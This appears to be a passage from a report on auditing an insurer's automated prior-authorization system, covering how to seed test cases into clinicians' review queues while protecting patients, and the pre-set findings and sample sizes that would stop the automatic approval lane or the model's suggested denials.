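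Airports routinely test their screeners with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the added threats. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who score below a minimum to training, and those screeners can't resume work until they pass a test.

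But a third of the images had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes will score well without getting better at finding real guns. In 2015, undercover teams got weapons or explosive materials past American checkpoints in 95% of their attempts, according to Good Morning America. That figure is consistent with the 88% because it covers the whole checkpoint rather than one X-ray image, but it shows how much a good score on inserted images can leave out. The insurer's seeded cases likewise can't test whether a real doctor's fax reaches the file.

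Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters on a screen. They found more of them when the researchers added trials with known targets, but mainly when those targets resembled the real ones. If all the insurer's seeded cases have physiotherapy notes in a scan, clinicians will get better at opening scans but may still miss a report that belongs to another patient. The seeded cases should therefore contain many kinds of mistakes, drawn from past overrides and successful appeals.

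Too many seeded cases can make people overcautious. In one simulated breast screening experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants found more of the real targets when others were inserted, but their false alarms almost tripled. Ten seeded cases a day would raise the share of wrong recommendations in the insurer's queue from 5% to about 7%, an increase that clinicians probably wouldn't notice.

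#### Protecting patients and informing reviewers

The insurer should never attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a real patient's request, because a clinician who misses it would deny that patient treatment. Even with invented patients, it needs some precautions:

- The patient, doctor and membership number are all invented.
- Only the test team and the finalising program can read the list of seeded requests.
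- The finalising program saves the clinician's answer in a separate test table. The `decision` table stays empty, so no letter or message goes out.
- The telephone number on the request reaches the test team, since a good clinician may call the doctor's office.
- Dashboards and training data leave out the test table.

Evans and colleagues took similar precautions, using fictitious names and blocking official reports. Their radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but learned that a case was a test only if they tried to enter a final abnormal report.

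The insurer should tell its clinicians that the queue contains test cases and how it uses the results, but not which cases are tests. It should show them the right answer immediately after each test case, as airports do, so that they learn from their misses. It should also promise not to discipline anyone over individual scores, since 17 cases are too few to justify that. The test team should stay out of sight. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that at some American airports the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint during covert tests, which may have warned the screeners.

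### Findings that should stop the automatic lane or the model

The insurer should write down its limits before it sees any results, because afterwards someone will have an explanation for every bad number. The ICO's audit toolkit expects a test plan with a sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and suggests manual review when automated decisions fall below the agreed level. For the insurer, the plan could include these rules:

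| Finding | What the insurer stops |
|---|---|
| The model's account can record a decision, or a denial has no person behind it | The automatic lane and all refusal letters, until staff have rechecked the decisions since the last passed test |
| The system approves requests while the model is off | The automatic lane |
| A downstream system acts on a recommendation | All recommendations to that system |
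| Clearly more automatic approvals are wrong than the insurer tolerates | The automatic lane for the treatments concerned |
| One group of patients gets wrong denials much more often than others | The model's suggestions for that group |
| Clinicians make more wrong denials with the model than without it, and the time saved isn't worth the harm | The model's suggestions to deny |

A single occurrence is enough for the first three, but the others require a calculation. If the insurer tolerates a 2% error rate, it should expect up to about 12 wrong approvals in a random sample of 600, and 21 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

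The insurer also needs evidence to reopen the lane. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong, it needs about 300 correct approvals in a row. This test is strict, since a lane with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about one time in five. A larger sample that allows a few mistakes would be fairer.

Closing the whole lane would send clinicians another 600 requests a day, or 120 hours of work. An insurer without 17 spare clinicians will be tempted to ignore its own rule and leave the lane open. It could instead agree in advance to use, for a few weeks, a fixed rule that approves every request for a treatment on the medical director's list, whatever the model suggests.

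A disparity doesn't always justify taking a model out of use. DWP found that its model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused referred requests from both groups at the same rate. DWP kept using the model and decided to retrain it. Keeping a model in use is easier to defend when a mistaken referral typically delays a payment by a day than when it could lead to a patient being wrongly refused an operation.

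To apply the last rule in the table, the insurer needs to know how well its clinicians decide without the model. It can send a random share of requests to clinicians who get no recommendation and no sorting, then have reviewers check decisions from both groups without knowing which group made them. Suppose the model saves four minutes of clinicians' time per request but causes one extra wrong denial in every 100 requests. The insurer then saves 400 minutes, or $1,000, for each extra wrong denial. If it values avoiding that patient's delay and pain at $5,000, it should stop using the model to suggest denials.
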